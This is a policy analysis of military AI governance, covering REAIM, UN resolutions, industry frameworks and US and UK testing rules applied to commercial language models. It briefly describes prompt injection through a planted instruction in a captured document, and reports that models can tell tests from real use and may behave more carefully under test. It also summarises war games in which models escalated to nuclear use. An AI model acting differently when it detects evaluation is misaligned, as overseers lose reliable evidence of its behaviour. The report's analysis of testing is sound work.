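A rival could learn from the first of these how a ministry approves AI, who reviews it and what the reviewers look for, but not which model the ministry had adopted or that the model had started proposing targets. The information is about procedure, whereas the Cold War notices gave the number of troops and the date. Still, a government that believes its neighbour repeats the tests whenever a system's task changes has slightly less reason to assume the worst.

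Inspectors would learn less from a visit than they did when they could count tanks, and a demonstration would show only the tasks that the host chose. Table-top exercises may be more useful, because officers who explain when they would trust a machine's warning reveal something about how their side would behave.

The crisis arrangements would be the most valuable of the four if a model's mistake were about to start a fight, but states need only consider them. The document also calls for "incident reporting and lessons learned", but lists this under action at the national level, together with audit trails and documentation. A ministry could therefore log and learn from every failure of its model without telling any other state.

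### General intelligence, but no general-purpose models

The document never mentions general-purpose models, or models that companies built for civilian customers, although some of the delegates' own ministries were already buying such products. The delegates did agree to warn of rapid advances "that may outpace assurance methods". The document's examples are artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most mental work, and artificial superintelligence, which would surpass them.

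The lack of a special clause for commercial models can be defended. The recommendations concern what armed forces do with AI, so they cover a language model that helps choose targets whether a state laboratory or a company built it. A special clause might even suggest that the other clauses did not apply to commercial models. This reasoning works well enough for everything that happens after armed forces adopt a model.

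It works badly for the earlier stages. The document promotes a "responsible by design" approach, which builds in principles of responsible use "from the earliest planning stages". Those stages take place in or near a defence ministry for a drone, but for the model in the example they took place at the company, long before it had a military customer.

The document's passages on industry do little to fill this gap. They call on states and companies to support joint initiatives and basic research, including research on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. This research might in time help a ministry understand a model it did not train. The passages also call on endorsing states to raise awareness of the three REAIM documents among their own companies, invite industry to work on how people and machines interact, and ask future hosts to strengthen links with companies to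 turn principles into guidance. But they do not call on companies to give military customers the records of how they trained a model, or to tell those customers when they change one.

### What the Global Commission wanted

The Netherlands launched the Global Commission on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (GC REAIM) at the 2023 summit. The commission published its report, *Responsible by Design*, in September 2025, and the Pathways document borrows the report's title and central idea. RSIS compared the two documents and found that they agree on testing. The commission wanted systematic and structured design, development and testing throughout a military AI system's life, and the states accepted this in general terms.

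The states accepted only two of the commission's five core recommendations, which were to anchor military AI in law and ethics and to have national policies that keep humans responsible. They left out a legally binding agreement on human control over nuclear launch decisions, a permanent mechanism for dialogue, and a central network of experts to spread knowledge. RSIS attributes the first omission to the nuclear powers, which do not want conditions on how they deploy their arsenals. It thinks states were wary of the other two because new bodies cost money to maintain.

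The permanent dialogue was probably the biggest loss for information-sharing. The 1972 naval agreement lasted partly because the parties reviewed it every year. Summits that change hosts each time, with no guarantee of another, are a poor substitute. The expert network might have mattered even more to small states, which would otherwise depend on a supplier to explain its own product.

The commission's secretariat, a Dutch research centre, also took up a problem that the document does not address. According to HCSS (2026), it held a workshop the day before the summit on a management tool that lists who is responsible for a task, who answers for it, who should give advice and who needs to know. Participants applied the tool to each stage in the life of a military AI system and looked at how responsibility passes from one actor to another. With a company's model, the most important transfer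 happens at adoption. A ministry could use such a table to find duties that nobody has taken on, but the table could not force a company to take them.

### The United Nations resolutions

Until 2024, governments discussed military AI at the UN almost entirely in terms of autonomous weapons. According to UNIDIR's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications for international peace*, that year's General Assembly resolution widened the subject to other military uses. The resolution encourages states to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI at every level, from national to global. In the First Committee, which handles disarmament and security, 165 states voted for it, North Korea and Russia voted against, and six abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.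 The Assembly adopted it on 24 December 2024 as resolution 79/239.

The General Assembly also asked the Secretary-General to report on the views of states, companies and other groups. The report, A/80/78, came out in mid-2025. Its contents pages list separate sections for the Red Cross, civil society, scientists and industry, and the Global Commission also contributed. Many states said that commercial firms often develop and maintain military AI, and that involving them would help keep rules technically realistic. They also insisted that governance decisions "should remain the sole prerogative of states".

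The United States voted for the first resolution but opposed the second, 80/58. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, quotes the American fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". The resolution did little more than arrange a three-day meeting, but the American objection was to control over a technology, which includes American companies' products, and not just to restrictions on soldiers. Klare connects this objection to technology executives' claims that international controls, however mild, would threaten their work on advanced models.

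In December 2025 the Assembly also adopted a resolution demanding human control over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, "pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons". The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, and the United Nations lists Britain, France, Russia and the United States among those against. The British, French and American governments had promised much the same human control in 2022, so they may have objected mainly to other parts of the resolution.

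### From the Geneva exchanges to the structured dialogues

The meeting arranged under resolution 80/58 took place in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026. The United States did not attend. Klare (2026), in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*, reports that participants considered measures ranging from a binding ban on AI in targeting systems to information exchanges and a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people. Russia rejected any binding measure. Most participants agreed at least that the talks should continue.

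Just Security reports that most states wanted a permanent UN process open to every member, and that many saw an open-ended working group as the obvious form. Several thought such a group should focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures. Russia was willing to talk only in a forum that worked by consensus and included all the big powers. It called REAIM "destructive" and proposed the UN Disarmament Commission as the venue. The United States had already kept that commission from meeting formally in 2026 by objecting to an agenda item on emerging technologies.

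China supported a new process and used the US absence to accuse Washington of weak oversight of its AI companies. The accusation was partly point-scoring, but it shows that at least one rival already regards the conduct of American developers as a security matter. A Pentagon promise about its own procedures would not address that concern.

On 30 October 2026 the First Committee approved a resolution that mandates structured dialogues in Geneva in 2027 and 2028. According to SIPRI's *Industry engagement in military AI policy and the risk of regulatory capture* (2026), states are to discuss what policy outcomes they want, which they have not yet agreed on in any forum. This appears to fall short of the working group that many had hoped for. Arab News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that separate UN talks on autonomous weapons ended in November with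 a commitment to develop regulations by 2028. The talks left open whether the regulations would be binding.

The dialogues have one clear advantage over REAIM and the Political Declaration as a setting for confidence-building measures, because Russia and China both came to the Geneva meeting. The United States did not attend, however. REAIM never invited Russia, and China has never endorsed the Declaration, so outside the talks on autonomous weapons no large forum brings all three countries together on military AI. Just Security suggests a consensus rule might draw in Washington and Moscow, because each could then block whatever it disliked. Requiring consensus would slow agreement, but confidence-building measures are of little use if the rivals they are meant to reassure have been outvoted.

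The United States has kept some ties to the UN's work on military AI. UNIDIR opened a Centre of Excellence on AI, Peace and Security in June, and its director, Robin Geiss, says that all five major nuclear powers, including the United States, have contributed money. ABC News' *New UN initiative will aim to tackle the military uses of AI* (2026) reports that the centre planned to open a forum on military AI in October for people from every relevant sector. Geiss was vague about what the forum would do. Still, American officials and company engineers may find it easier to attend a research institute's forum than a UN negotiation their government has denounced.

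### Two tracks for one model

All these UN texts apply to AI "in the military domain". The phrase describes an area of activity, not a type of technology, so whether the talks cover a model depends on who uses it and for what. UNODA's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain* explains that the Assembly had passed several resolutions on peaceful uses of AI before it first considered military uses in 2024. The two subjects have remained separate. In November 2026 the Second Committee, which handles economic questions, approved a draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports a vote of 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, after objections from the United States and the European Union.

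For most weapons the division causes no trouble, because weapons such as missiles have no earlier civilian use for diplomats to consider. The model in the example falls under each track in turn. It is a matter for the economists while the company is training and selling it, and becomes one for the disarmament diplomats in week six, although the model is the same and the company still sells it to everyone else. Neither committee is responsible for considering what the company should pass to the ministry at that point.

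The preamble to the UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain and implications for peace* (2024) affirms that international law applies "throughout the life cycle" of AI capabilities in the military domain. This wording could cover the training of a general-purpose model that a military later buys. As with the Political Declaration, that depends on whether the model's life cycle begins with training or with adoption. The resolution leaves this open, so the states that take part in the dialogues could decide it. Starting with training would let them discuss what companies do before a sale, though states that are home to large developers would find it more convenient to start with adoption.

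### UNIDIR's framework for companies

At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN's human rights office launched a Framework of Responsible Industry Behaviour for AI in the Military Domain. The framework is to be a set of voluntary guidelines to give companies a common baseline and help governments buy responsibly. UNIDIR argues that companies' decisions on design, data, testing and support after delivery directly affect how reliable a military system is and how much harm it may do.

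UNIDIR was still looking for collaborators on the guidelines in February. In late October, ABC News reported that it was still developing them and was holding consultations that week for defence technology firms, software developers, subcontractors and investors. The word "launched" therefore overstates how far the work had got. Helping to write the framework does not mean that a company endorses it or promises to follow it.

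Even so, it could address the part of a model's life cycle that the REAIM and UN texts leave out. If the final version covered general-purpose models, it could set out which test results a developer should give a defence ministry and how much notice the developer should give of an update. A small ministry could then copy those terms into its contract instead of drafting its own. If companies published the terms they had agreed to, a rival might also learn something from them.

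Whether it does any of this depends on who takes part. At the launch, UNIDIR named collaborators from Microsoft, Hitachi America and the Japan Defense Technology Foundation. Microsoft is a major supplier of AI to governments, but the list does not include OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which make the strongest public models. The framework is also about AI "in the military domain", so a developer could argue that it does not cover a model trained for the general public until a defence ministry becomes a customer.

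### The risk of regulatory capture

The argument for bringing companies into these talks is largely practical. Companies know how they trained their models, which tests the models failed and what the next version will be able to do. Diplomats who write rules without that knowledge may demand evidence that does not exist or overlook what is available. Rules on the early stages of a model's life cycle will also have little effect unless the company carries them out.

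SIPRI accepts much of this but warns of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains undue influence over the rules that govern it. Alexander Blanchard and Laura Bruun wrote the warning, drawing on a new SIPRI report, *Mapping the Military Artificial Intelligence Industry*. De Robertis (2026), in *Chi controlla l'IA militare?*, describes the change behind that report, the entry of large technology companies and specialised AI start-ups into the defence industry. SIPRI (2026) does not oppose contact between states and companies, having hosted a closed dialogue between them in September.

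Blanchard and Bruun mainly argue that states can formally control a decision without making it independently. They can insist that governance is their prerogative, keep every vote for themselves and still adopt whatever the industry suggests. In SIPRI's view, independence depends on whether officials deal with companies "from a position of informed authority" and set the terms on which companies take part.

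Suppose states wanted developers to show defence ministries the sources of their training data. A company might reply that it kept no usable records, or that nobody could sort through so much text. Either might be true, but the company might also prefer not to reveal what it had copied or how it had gained an edge on its competitors. An official who has never worked on a large model cannot easily tell whether the company is unable to comply or unwilling to, and the person best able to explain the difference works for the company.

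Developers know things that governments do not, which makes them indispensable to the talks but also makes it hard for governments to check what they say. Excluding them would remove their influence from the talks but leave governments just as uninformed. It would also not stop lobbying at home, where companies may already have helped to shape the positions that their governments bring to Geneva.

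Microsoft, which collaborated on UNIDIR's framework, also helps fund the institute's Security and Technology Programme alongside seven governments, as disclosed in Afina's acknowledgements. This can complicate matters further, though it does not show that Microsoft has influenced the guidelines. It also shows how few organisations have both the knowledge and the money to keep such work going.

Governments would be better protected by having their own experts who can test a model and recognise a weak excuse. Large states can afford such experts, but most of the countries that endorsed the Pathways document or came to Geneva cannot, at least for frontier models. Just Security suggests that the Nairobi summit should begin by giving countries of the global south better access to the people who develop the technology. These countries need that access, but they would also be the least able to judge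 what the developers told them. That is a good reason to revive the commission's idea of a shared network of experts before the summit opens.

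## Military testing rules applied to general-purpose models

The Political Declaration and the Pathways to Action both call for rigorous testing but leave it to national rules to explain how to carry it out. Two countries have published unusually detailed rules: the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) and the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. Officials wrote both for their own staff, but foreign governments can also read them.

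Both are due for revision. The Pentagon first issued its directive in 2012, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) dates the latest update to January 2023. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to issue a new version and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed on 3 September, apparently without a published update, so the 2023 text remains the best guide to American practice. JSP 936 is supposed to be reviewed at least every two years, so a review was due in November 2026, but the November 2024 version still seems to be current. Part 2 of JSP 936, which contains the practical guidance, is not public.

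### Which systems the rules cover

The directive covers weapons, and it defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. The directive does not cover cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles or anything that is not a weapon system, so it would not cover the model in the running example while it summarises intelligence reports.

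The answer is less clear a year later, when the same model proposes targets. Semi-autonomous weapons include those that point out or rank potential targets for operators, but the software has to be part of a weapon system, and a language model in a headquarters is not part of any particular missile. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* finds it unclear where AI that plans and advises fits among the Pentagon's categories. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the software "kill chain", which runs from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. If the Pentagon agreed, the directive's testing rules would apply to the model, but its requirement for senior approval probably would not, because semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from it.

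JSP 936 is much broader. Its examples include language models used in human resources and tools that suggest courses of action to commanders. It excludes predictive text and common office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where their output carries little risk. A summarising tool might therefore start outside the rules, if someone regards it as office software, and come under them only once officers rely on its output.

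### Defining the use

Military testing starts with a description of what the system is meant to do. Before formal development of most autonomous weapons begins, three senior Pentagon officials must verify that the weapon can complete an attack within the time, area and other limits its commander intends, and that it will otherwise break off the attack or seek new instructions. Engineers building a drone to search one valley for radar transmitters for forty minutes, for example, would know the terrain, the season and roughly how the transmitters behave, and could plan their tests around those conditions.

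The ministry could describe its model's job just as briefly, as summarising reports in three languages, but the conditions are harder to specify. An input can be anything an analyst types or a file contains, including sarcasm, a badly scanned table or a report that contradicts itself. JSP 936 says a key strength of AI is that it can handle a range of inputs too large and complex for ordinary software, but this also means that testers can never list and try them all.

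A contractor can restrict the tool's inputs, for example by having it accept only reports in a standard format and refuse questions on other subjects. The tests then cover a larger share of what can happen. But the ministry gives up some of the flexibility it bought the model for, and its staff will keep asking for looser limits.

### Verification without the training data

Engineers next verify the system by checking it against written requirements, and validate it by checking that it does what its users need. The drone might have to recognise a certain transmitter at a certain distance. There is no such specification for a good summary, which should leave out most of the report and keep what matters, and two experienced analysts may disagree about what that is. The ministry therefore has to write scoring rules before it can count failures.

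The directive also requires data sources that the relevant staff can audit and explain. For a purchased model, this requirement runs into the same difficulty as the Declaration's audit measure, and the ministry's lack of access to the training data also makes its tests less reliable. If the ministry tests the model on old reports that have appeared online, the model may have been trained on them, in which case it will do worse on new ones. The ministry can write new test cases and keep them secret, but it has to keep writing more because a company that sees the cases may use them, even by accident, to train the next version.

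### Trials in realistic conditions

In operational testing, people like a system's eventual users try it in conditions like those of war. Under the directive, testers should assume that adversaries will adapt and take countermeasures, and should look for unanticipated behaviour. An adversary might jam a drone's signals or set out decoys. It might mislead a language model by planting text, a technique known as prompt injection. For example, a captured document might include an instruction for any machine that reads it to leave out the third paragraph.

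The June memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance under varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing a model only on its approved task would not show that it is robust in this sense, so the ministry would also have to test how the model responds when an officer asks it for something else.

Unlike a tank, a language model can sometimes distinguish a test from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) had models sort 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets into tests and real use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.92 for people. Newer models may well do better.

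If a model recognises a test and behaves more carefully than it would in real use, the measured failure rate will be too low, however many trials of the same kind the ministry adds. One remedy is to run the model on live reports alongside the analysts for some months, with nobody acting on the output. This removes most of the clues that it is being tested, but it is slow, and the ministry cannot use it to test the model for a war that has not started.

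### Approval

Three senior officials review an autonomous weapon again before fielding. They check the test results, operator training, the legal review and the plans for monitoring the weapon in service. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the review for urgent military need. Steene and Jenks cite these reviews as an example of the senior oversight that the Political Declaration calls for.

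Approval depends on somebody noticing that it is needed. The American reviews happen before development and before fielding. A military is unlikely to miss these stages when it buys a drone, but it can easily miss them when a model already in use takes on a new task. The directive defines fielding broadly, as placing a weapon system into operational use whatever the method of acquisition. This could include starting to use an existing model for targeting, but only if the model already counts as a weapon system.

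*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's rules for buying software to a fictional targeting AI. The core guidance has no document dedicated to human oversight of AI, and the wider set of policies covers the subject only partly. The policies include ethical principles but give programme offices too little help in turning them into requirements they can check.

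JSP 936 leaves more to judgement. Confidence in a system must match the reliance that people place on it, and the officials who own the risk must judge the evidence throughout the system's life. In principle, this covers a system that moves from producing summaries to identifying targets. When a unit repurposes older AI, JSP 936 recommends, but does not require, that staff bring it into line with the rules as far as possible. Where they cannot comply, they must assess and manage the extra risk. The ministry's cover note calls the rules an "ideal end state" because many of the supporting tools were still in development.

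### Retesting after a change

The directive covers changes made to weapons after they enter service. Testers must check that new software has not degraded critical safety features. An autonomous weapon that went through senior review needs new approvals if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures change substantially. If engineers add or revise an "operating state", such as a search mode, the Pentagon's operational test office can order tests of that state, and perhaps of the whole system.

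Engineers can list a drone's operating states, such as transit, search, attack and return, but they can't make a comparable list for a language model. When a company retrains the model, the change is spread across billions of parameters, and training that improves its Arabic may also cause it to start rounding casualty figures. A defence ministry can't identify the part that changed and test only that.

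The June memorandum orders American agencies to ensure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can disable a system that US forces depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. A ministry with a contract clause like this could keep the old version until it had tested the new one. But the company would not have to explain what it had changed, and the memorandum also presses agencies to adopt the newest models quickly.

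A model's data can go out of date even when the model doesn't change. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* reports that early in the 2026 war with Iran, American forces mistakenly struck a girls' school that reportedly outdated data had labelled as a military facility. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) says that an algorithm reportedly identified the target and that human oversight did not catch the error. Tests of the algorithm alone might have found nothing wrong, since an algorithm can work correctly and still recommend the wrong target if its data is false. For autonomous weapons, the directive requires monitoring that detects changes in data inputs and use. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) extends the idea to American defence AI generally, with a plan for maintaining assurance after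 fielding.

Other American guidance is changing. The Pentagon's AI office issued a toolkit in December 2024 to help project teams assess generative AI, which produces text or images. The June memorandum rescinded the Biden administration's national security memorandum on AI, along with its associated guidance. It also ordered officials to submit standard test methods within 120 days, by early October.

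### How many trials would be enough

The directive requires tests of whether the AI in a weapon is robust and whether engineers can quickly reprogram it, so NOTUS is a little harsh in describing it as lacking specific testing protocols for AI. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update at the Pentagon, told NOTUS that its drafters meant it to adapt to new technologies. But the directive requires "sufficient confidence" without quantifying it, and JSP 936 states explicitly that it does not provide a scale of dependability.

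Suppose the ministry wants to be 95% confident that its model fails less than once in 1,000 uses, where a failure means leaving out a fact that would have changed the analyst's conclusion. If the true failure rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure would be 0.999 to the power *n*. The ministry needs 2,995 trials without a failure to bring this chance down to 5%. Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives a close estimate of 3,000.

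| Highest acceptable failure rate | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 59 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

A plan that allows one failure needs about 4,700 trials at the 1-in-1,000 level, and one that allows two needs about 6,300. A model that fails once in 2,000 uses has half the failure rate the ministry allows, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure.

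For a single-purpose system, 3,000 trials may be manageable, but if the ministry has twenty uses for its model, it needs about 60,000. An analyst who took ten minutes to judge each result would need 10,000 hours, or about six working years. If the company issues four versions a year and each must be tested from scratch, the total is 240,000 trials a year. These trials give 95% confidence for each use separately. To be 95% confident about all twenty at once, the ministry would need about 6,000 trials for each use, or 120,000 per version.

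These figures assume that the trials resemble real use, the failure rate stays constant, the testers recognise every failure, and each trial is independent of the others. Some of these assumptions are optimistic. For example, the trials might not be independent if the ministry made its 3,000 test reports by rewriting 100 real ones thirty times each. If the model handled all thirty versions of a report equally well or badly, the ministry would in effect have run only 100 trials, and finding no failures would show only that the failure rate is below about 3 in 100.

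Risk-based testing would cut the total from 60,000 trials to about 11,700 if the ministry kept the 1-in-1,000 standard for three of its twenty uses, accepted 1 in 100 for seven, and accepted 1 in 20 for the ten that matter least. The saving would shrink if one of the uses were targeting and the ministry required 1 in 10,000 for it, which takes 30,000 trials by itself.

Human reviewers can also catch a model's mistakes. If they caught nine out of ten, a model that failed once in 100 times would lead to an overall failure rate of 1 in 1,000, and about 300 trials would be enough to test the model. The ministry would then also have to test the reviewers, under conditions that match the pace and monotony of the real job.

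Finally, the ministry could reuse evidence. If half of the old trials still counted for a new version, it would need 1,500 new ones for each use. This would be justified only if the ministry knew that the update had not changed the relevant behaviour, and the company is best placed to know that. A contract requiring the company to describe each change could therefore save a good deal of testing. Without one, the ministry can rerun its old cases automatically and look for differences, which takes little effort but may miss changes the old cases did not cover.

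### Language models in simulated crises

A war game is the nearest thing to a realistic trial for a model that advises commanders or leaders. Researchers have run several with commercial models, mostly to test whether the models would escalate a conflict.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight fictional nations over fourteen days. In each run, one model played all eight nations and chose from 27 actions, from diplomatic visits to a nuclear strike. The researchers ran each of five models (GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without safety training) ten times in each of three scenarios: a neutral start, an invasion and a cyberattack. All five escalated at times, in ways hard to predict, and tended to build up arms. The version of GPT-4 without safety training was the most violent,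 and once gave having nuclear weapons as its reason for using them. Nuclear strikes were rare across the runs.

Those models are now outdated. Kenneth Payne of King's College London published a newer set of games in *AI Arms and Influence* in February 2026. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played against one another as leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and an action, which did not have to match the signal. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, but all-out nuclear attacks were rare. The models never used any of the eight kinds of concession available to them, which ranged up to complete surrender.

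The results on deadlines are more useful to testers. GPT-5.2 was restrained in the open-ended games and lost them all. When it knew that a game would end at a fixed turn, it escalated sharply and won 75% of the time. A ministry that had tested it only without a deadline would have approved it as a cautious adviser, but it would have been much less cautious in a crisis with an ultimatum.

One objection is that the prompts produce the results. A model told that it leads a nuclear power in a contest, and given a numbered list of attacks to choose from, may respond as if attacking were the point of the game. In *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) instead let five models answer in their own words. The answers still varied a great deal between runs. For most of the models, rewording a question without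 changing its meaning could affect the answers more than the randomness in how models choose words. This inconsistency makes any single escalation figure less trustworthy, but it is also a problem for the ministry, because its officers will not all word their questions alike.

The games also lack realism. Nobody dies, the models don't answer to a cabinet or voters, and no government has proposed letting a chatbot decide on nuclear war. The games don't show that people would have behaved better, either. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared 214 national security experts with several OpenAI models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models and the experts broadly agreed but differed significantly on particular actions. When the models simulated discussions among advisers, the discussions were implausibly harmonious, so a commander who used such a model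 to hear other views might hear too few.

The 21 games also cannot support a forecast. Even if they were independent, nuclear use in 20 of them would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 76% to almost 100%, and that rate would apply only to Payne's game. Newer models have also replaced all three that he tested, so a ministry would have to run the games again. The games are better evidence about testing than about war, because they show that a change in conditions as small as a deadline can reverse a model's behaviour. A ministry therefore has to test across the conditions it expects.

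### The offices that do the testing

Under the directive, the US operational test office (formally the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation) oversees standards for realistic trials, sets the rules for collecting data after a weapon enters service, and directs much of the retesting after a change. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and end its contractor support. He said that this would save more than $300 million a year and that the office duplicated work done elsewhere.

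His argument has some merit, because the armed services run most of the tests themselves and the directive gives them that duty. But a service that has spent years on a weapon wants it to pass, and the office is useful because it does not share that interest. The cuts have also continued. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's latest budget request would reduce the office's funding by two-thirds.

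Congress may give the smaller office more to do. In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law and make the office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons and military AI work as expected against adaptive adversaries. The bill would also create a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The House committee's version defers more to the Pentagon, and Liang says it is uncertain whether the Senate text will get through Congress.

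In Britain, Cole and Wilkinson call for guardrails that include mandatory testing and openness about how the government carries out its policies. The government plans to spend more than $6.6 billion on autonomous systems by 2030. JSP 936 already makes a good deal compulsory on paper, so much of what they want may mainly require finishing its supporting tools and limiting its exceptions. A partnership signed with Ukraine in August 2026 gives Britain battlefield data for training its military AI, which might also make its tests more realistic, at least for a war like the one in Ukraine.

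Cole and Wilkinson also describe worries in Westminster about a "kill switch", the risk that someone else could turn off the American technology Britain relies on. The June memorandum protects American forces from that risk, but not allies who use the same companies' models. British testers therefore have to consider whether the same model will still be available next month, as well as whether it works.

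### Shared test methods as a confidence-building measure

If states tested military AI in similar ways, each could better understand what the others meant by "tested" without having to reveal everything they found. The table compares what they might share.

| What a state shares | What a rival learns | What the state might give away |
|---|---|---|
| Its testing procedure | Which checks a system must pass before use | The kinds of test it leaves out |
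| A common method, tried on a publicly available model | Whether both sides count failures in the same way | Little, since neither side's own system takes part |
| Notice that it has retested a system | That something changed and someone checked it | That the system, or a new task for it, exists |
| Scores and failure rates | How far the state can rely on the system | Where the system is weak |

The United States and Britain already publish parts of their procedures. The June memorandum could add to this, since it orders standard methods and provides for their publication "where appropriate". The United States discloses much less about particular weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) found that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which ones had gone through the directive's review. Rivals therefore cannot learn whether a given weapon was reviewed, even though they can read what the review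 involves.

Joint testing of a public model looks like the most promising measure, and general-purpose models make it easier. Two states could take a model that anyone can download, agree on a task such as summarising invented reports of a border clash, and compare the failures they count. In a rough precedent from the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists measured a nuclear explosion at each other's test sites in 1988 to compare their ways of estimating its force. Testing a public AI model would not require either side to let the other near a military site.

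A rival state may also be able to check some test results itself. Unlike a missile, the commercial model inside a military system is often something a rival can obtain and run the agreed tests on. The tests would reveal nothing about the instructions, files and fine-tuning that the ministry had added. The rival might also find weaknesses to exploit, but that risk exists whether or not the two states cooperate, because the model is publicly available.

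A ministry can publish its testing method while keeping the test cases secret. Publishing the cases would let companies train their models to pass them, and would show an enemy which tricks the ministry had thought of. Exchanging a few retired cases would be safer, and enough to show how strict each side's tests were.

Shared testing rules would be easiest to start among allies, but even they still have work to do. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional journal, compares Britain's "appropriate human oversight" with NATO's "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and the two phrases could lead to different tests of the same tool. In 2023, a NATO review board set out to write a certification standard for responsible AI, and the alliance's revised AI strategy of July 2024 called for an alliance-wide approach to testing. No finished standard appears to be public.

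An old objection to sharing test methods with a rival is that better testing makes its weapons more reliable. This is a serious concern with methods for measuring how accurately a model picks targets, since they would help the other side fight. But tests of whether a model escalates under a deadline, infers a nonexistent attack from an ambiguous report, or ignores an order to stop would mostly help both sides avoid a war that neither wanted. States could share those methods first and keep the ones on accuracy to themselves.

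## The Pentagon's contracts with frontier AI companies

A defence ministry is in the best position to get test evidence from a model's developer before it signs a contract. The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has signed contracts with most of the leading American developers since 2025. Governments normally keep the terms of such contracts private, but a public dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, revealed some of them.

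### From trial contracts to classified networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO, 2025) announced contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Each contract was worth up to $200 million, according to GovCon Wire's *CDAO Partners With Frontier AI Companies to Strengthen National Security Capabilities*. The companies may have earned much less than that. They were to build agentic workflows, in which a model carries out a series of steps.

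On 9 December 2025, the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced GenAI.mil, a platform that offers commercial models for office work to all of the department's roughly three million staff. It opened with Google's Gemini (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*) and could handle sensitive but unclassified information. The department added ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in the summer of 2026.

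In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, DefenseScoop's Vincent (2026) reports mixed accounts of GenAI.mil from officials. One refused to look at any work that staff had not run through AI at least once. Another said that paying for Claude at home made it possible to do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, partly because GenAI.mil did not let users build agents or connect it to their email.

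Anthropic was the first frontier AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks, according to *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). Amodei, the company's chief executive, listed intelligence analysis, simulation, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses of Claude. Some of this work went through the Maven Smart System, a military data platform run by the software company Palantir.

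The best-sourced wartime use is in Iran. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (17 March 2026) cited Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, on how long it would take to start replacing the Anthropic products then in use in American operations there. CBS News had already reported that use, according to *Pentagon Used Anthropic’s Claude in Iran War Despite Federal Ban* (Ticong, 2026). Stanley's remarks confirm that the military used Claude in the war, but not whether Claude was sorting reports or proposing targets, the difference that would matter most to a rival.

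On 1 May 2026, the Department of War's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* listed eight companies whose technology the department would put on classified networks: SpaceX (which had absorbed xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. The department called all eight frontier AI companies, although NVIDIA is best known for chips and several of the others for cloud computing. Of the four companies that won contracts in 2025, only Anthropic was missing from the list.

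### Hegseth's January 2026 strategy

The dispute with Anthropic grew out of a change in what the Pentagon wanted from its suppliers. In a strategy memo of 9 January 2026, the Department of War (2026) set out to become an "AI-first" force. Hegseth, who signed the memo, told officials that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future.

He ordered the AI office to arrange with suppliers for the forces to get the newest models "within 30 days of public release". Speed of delivery was to be "a primary procurement criterion". He argued that the department could not work with models that were months or years old, and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not define alignment, which in AI research means how far a model pursues what people intend, but in an office memo could also mean agreement between departments.

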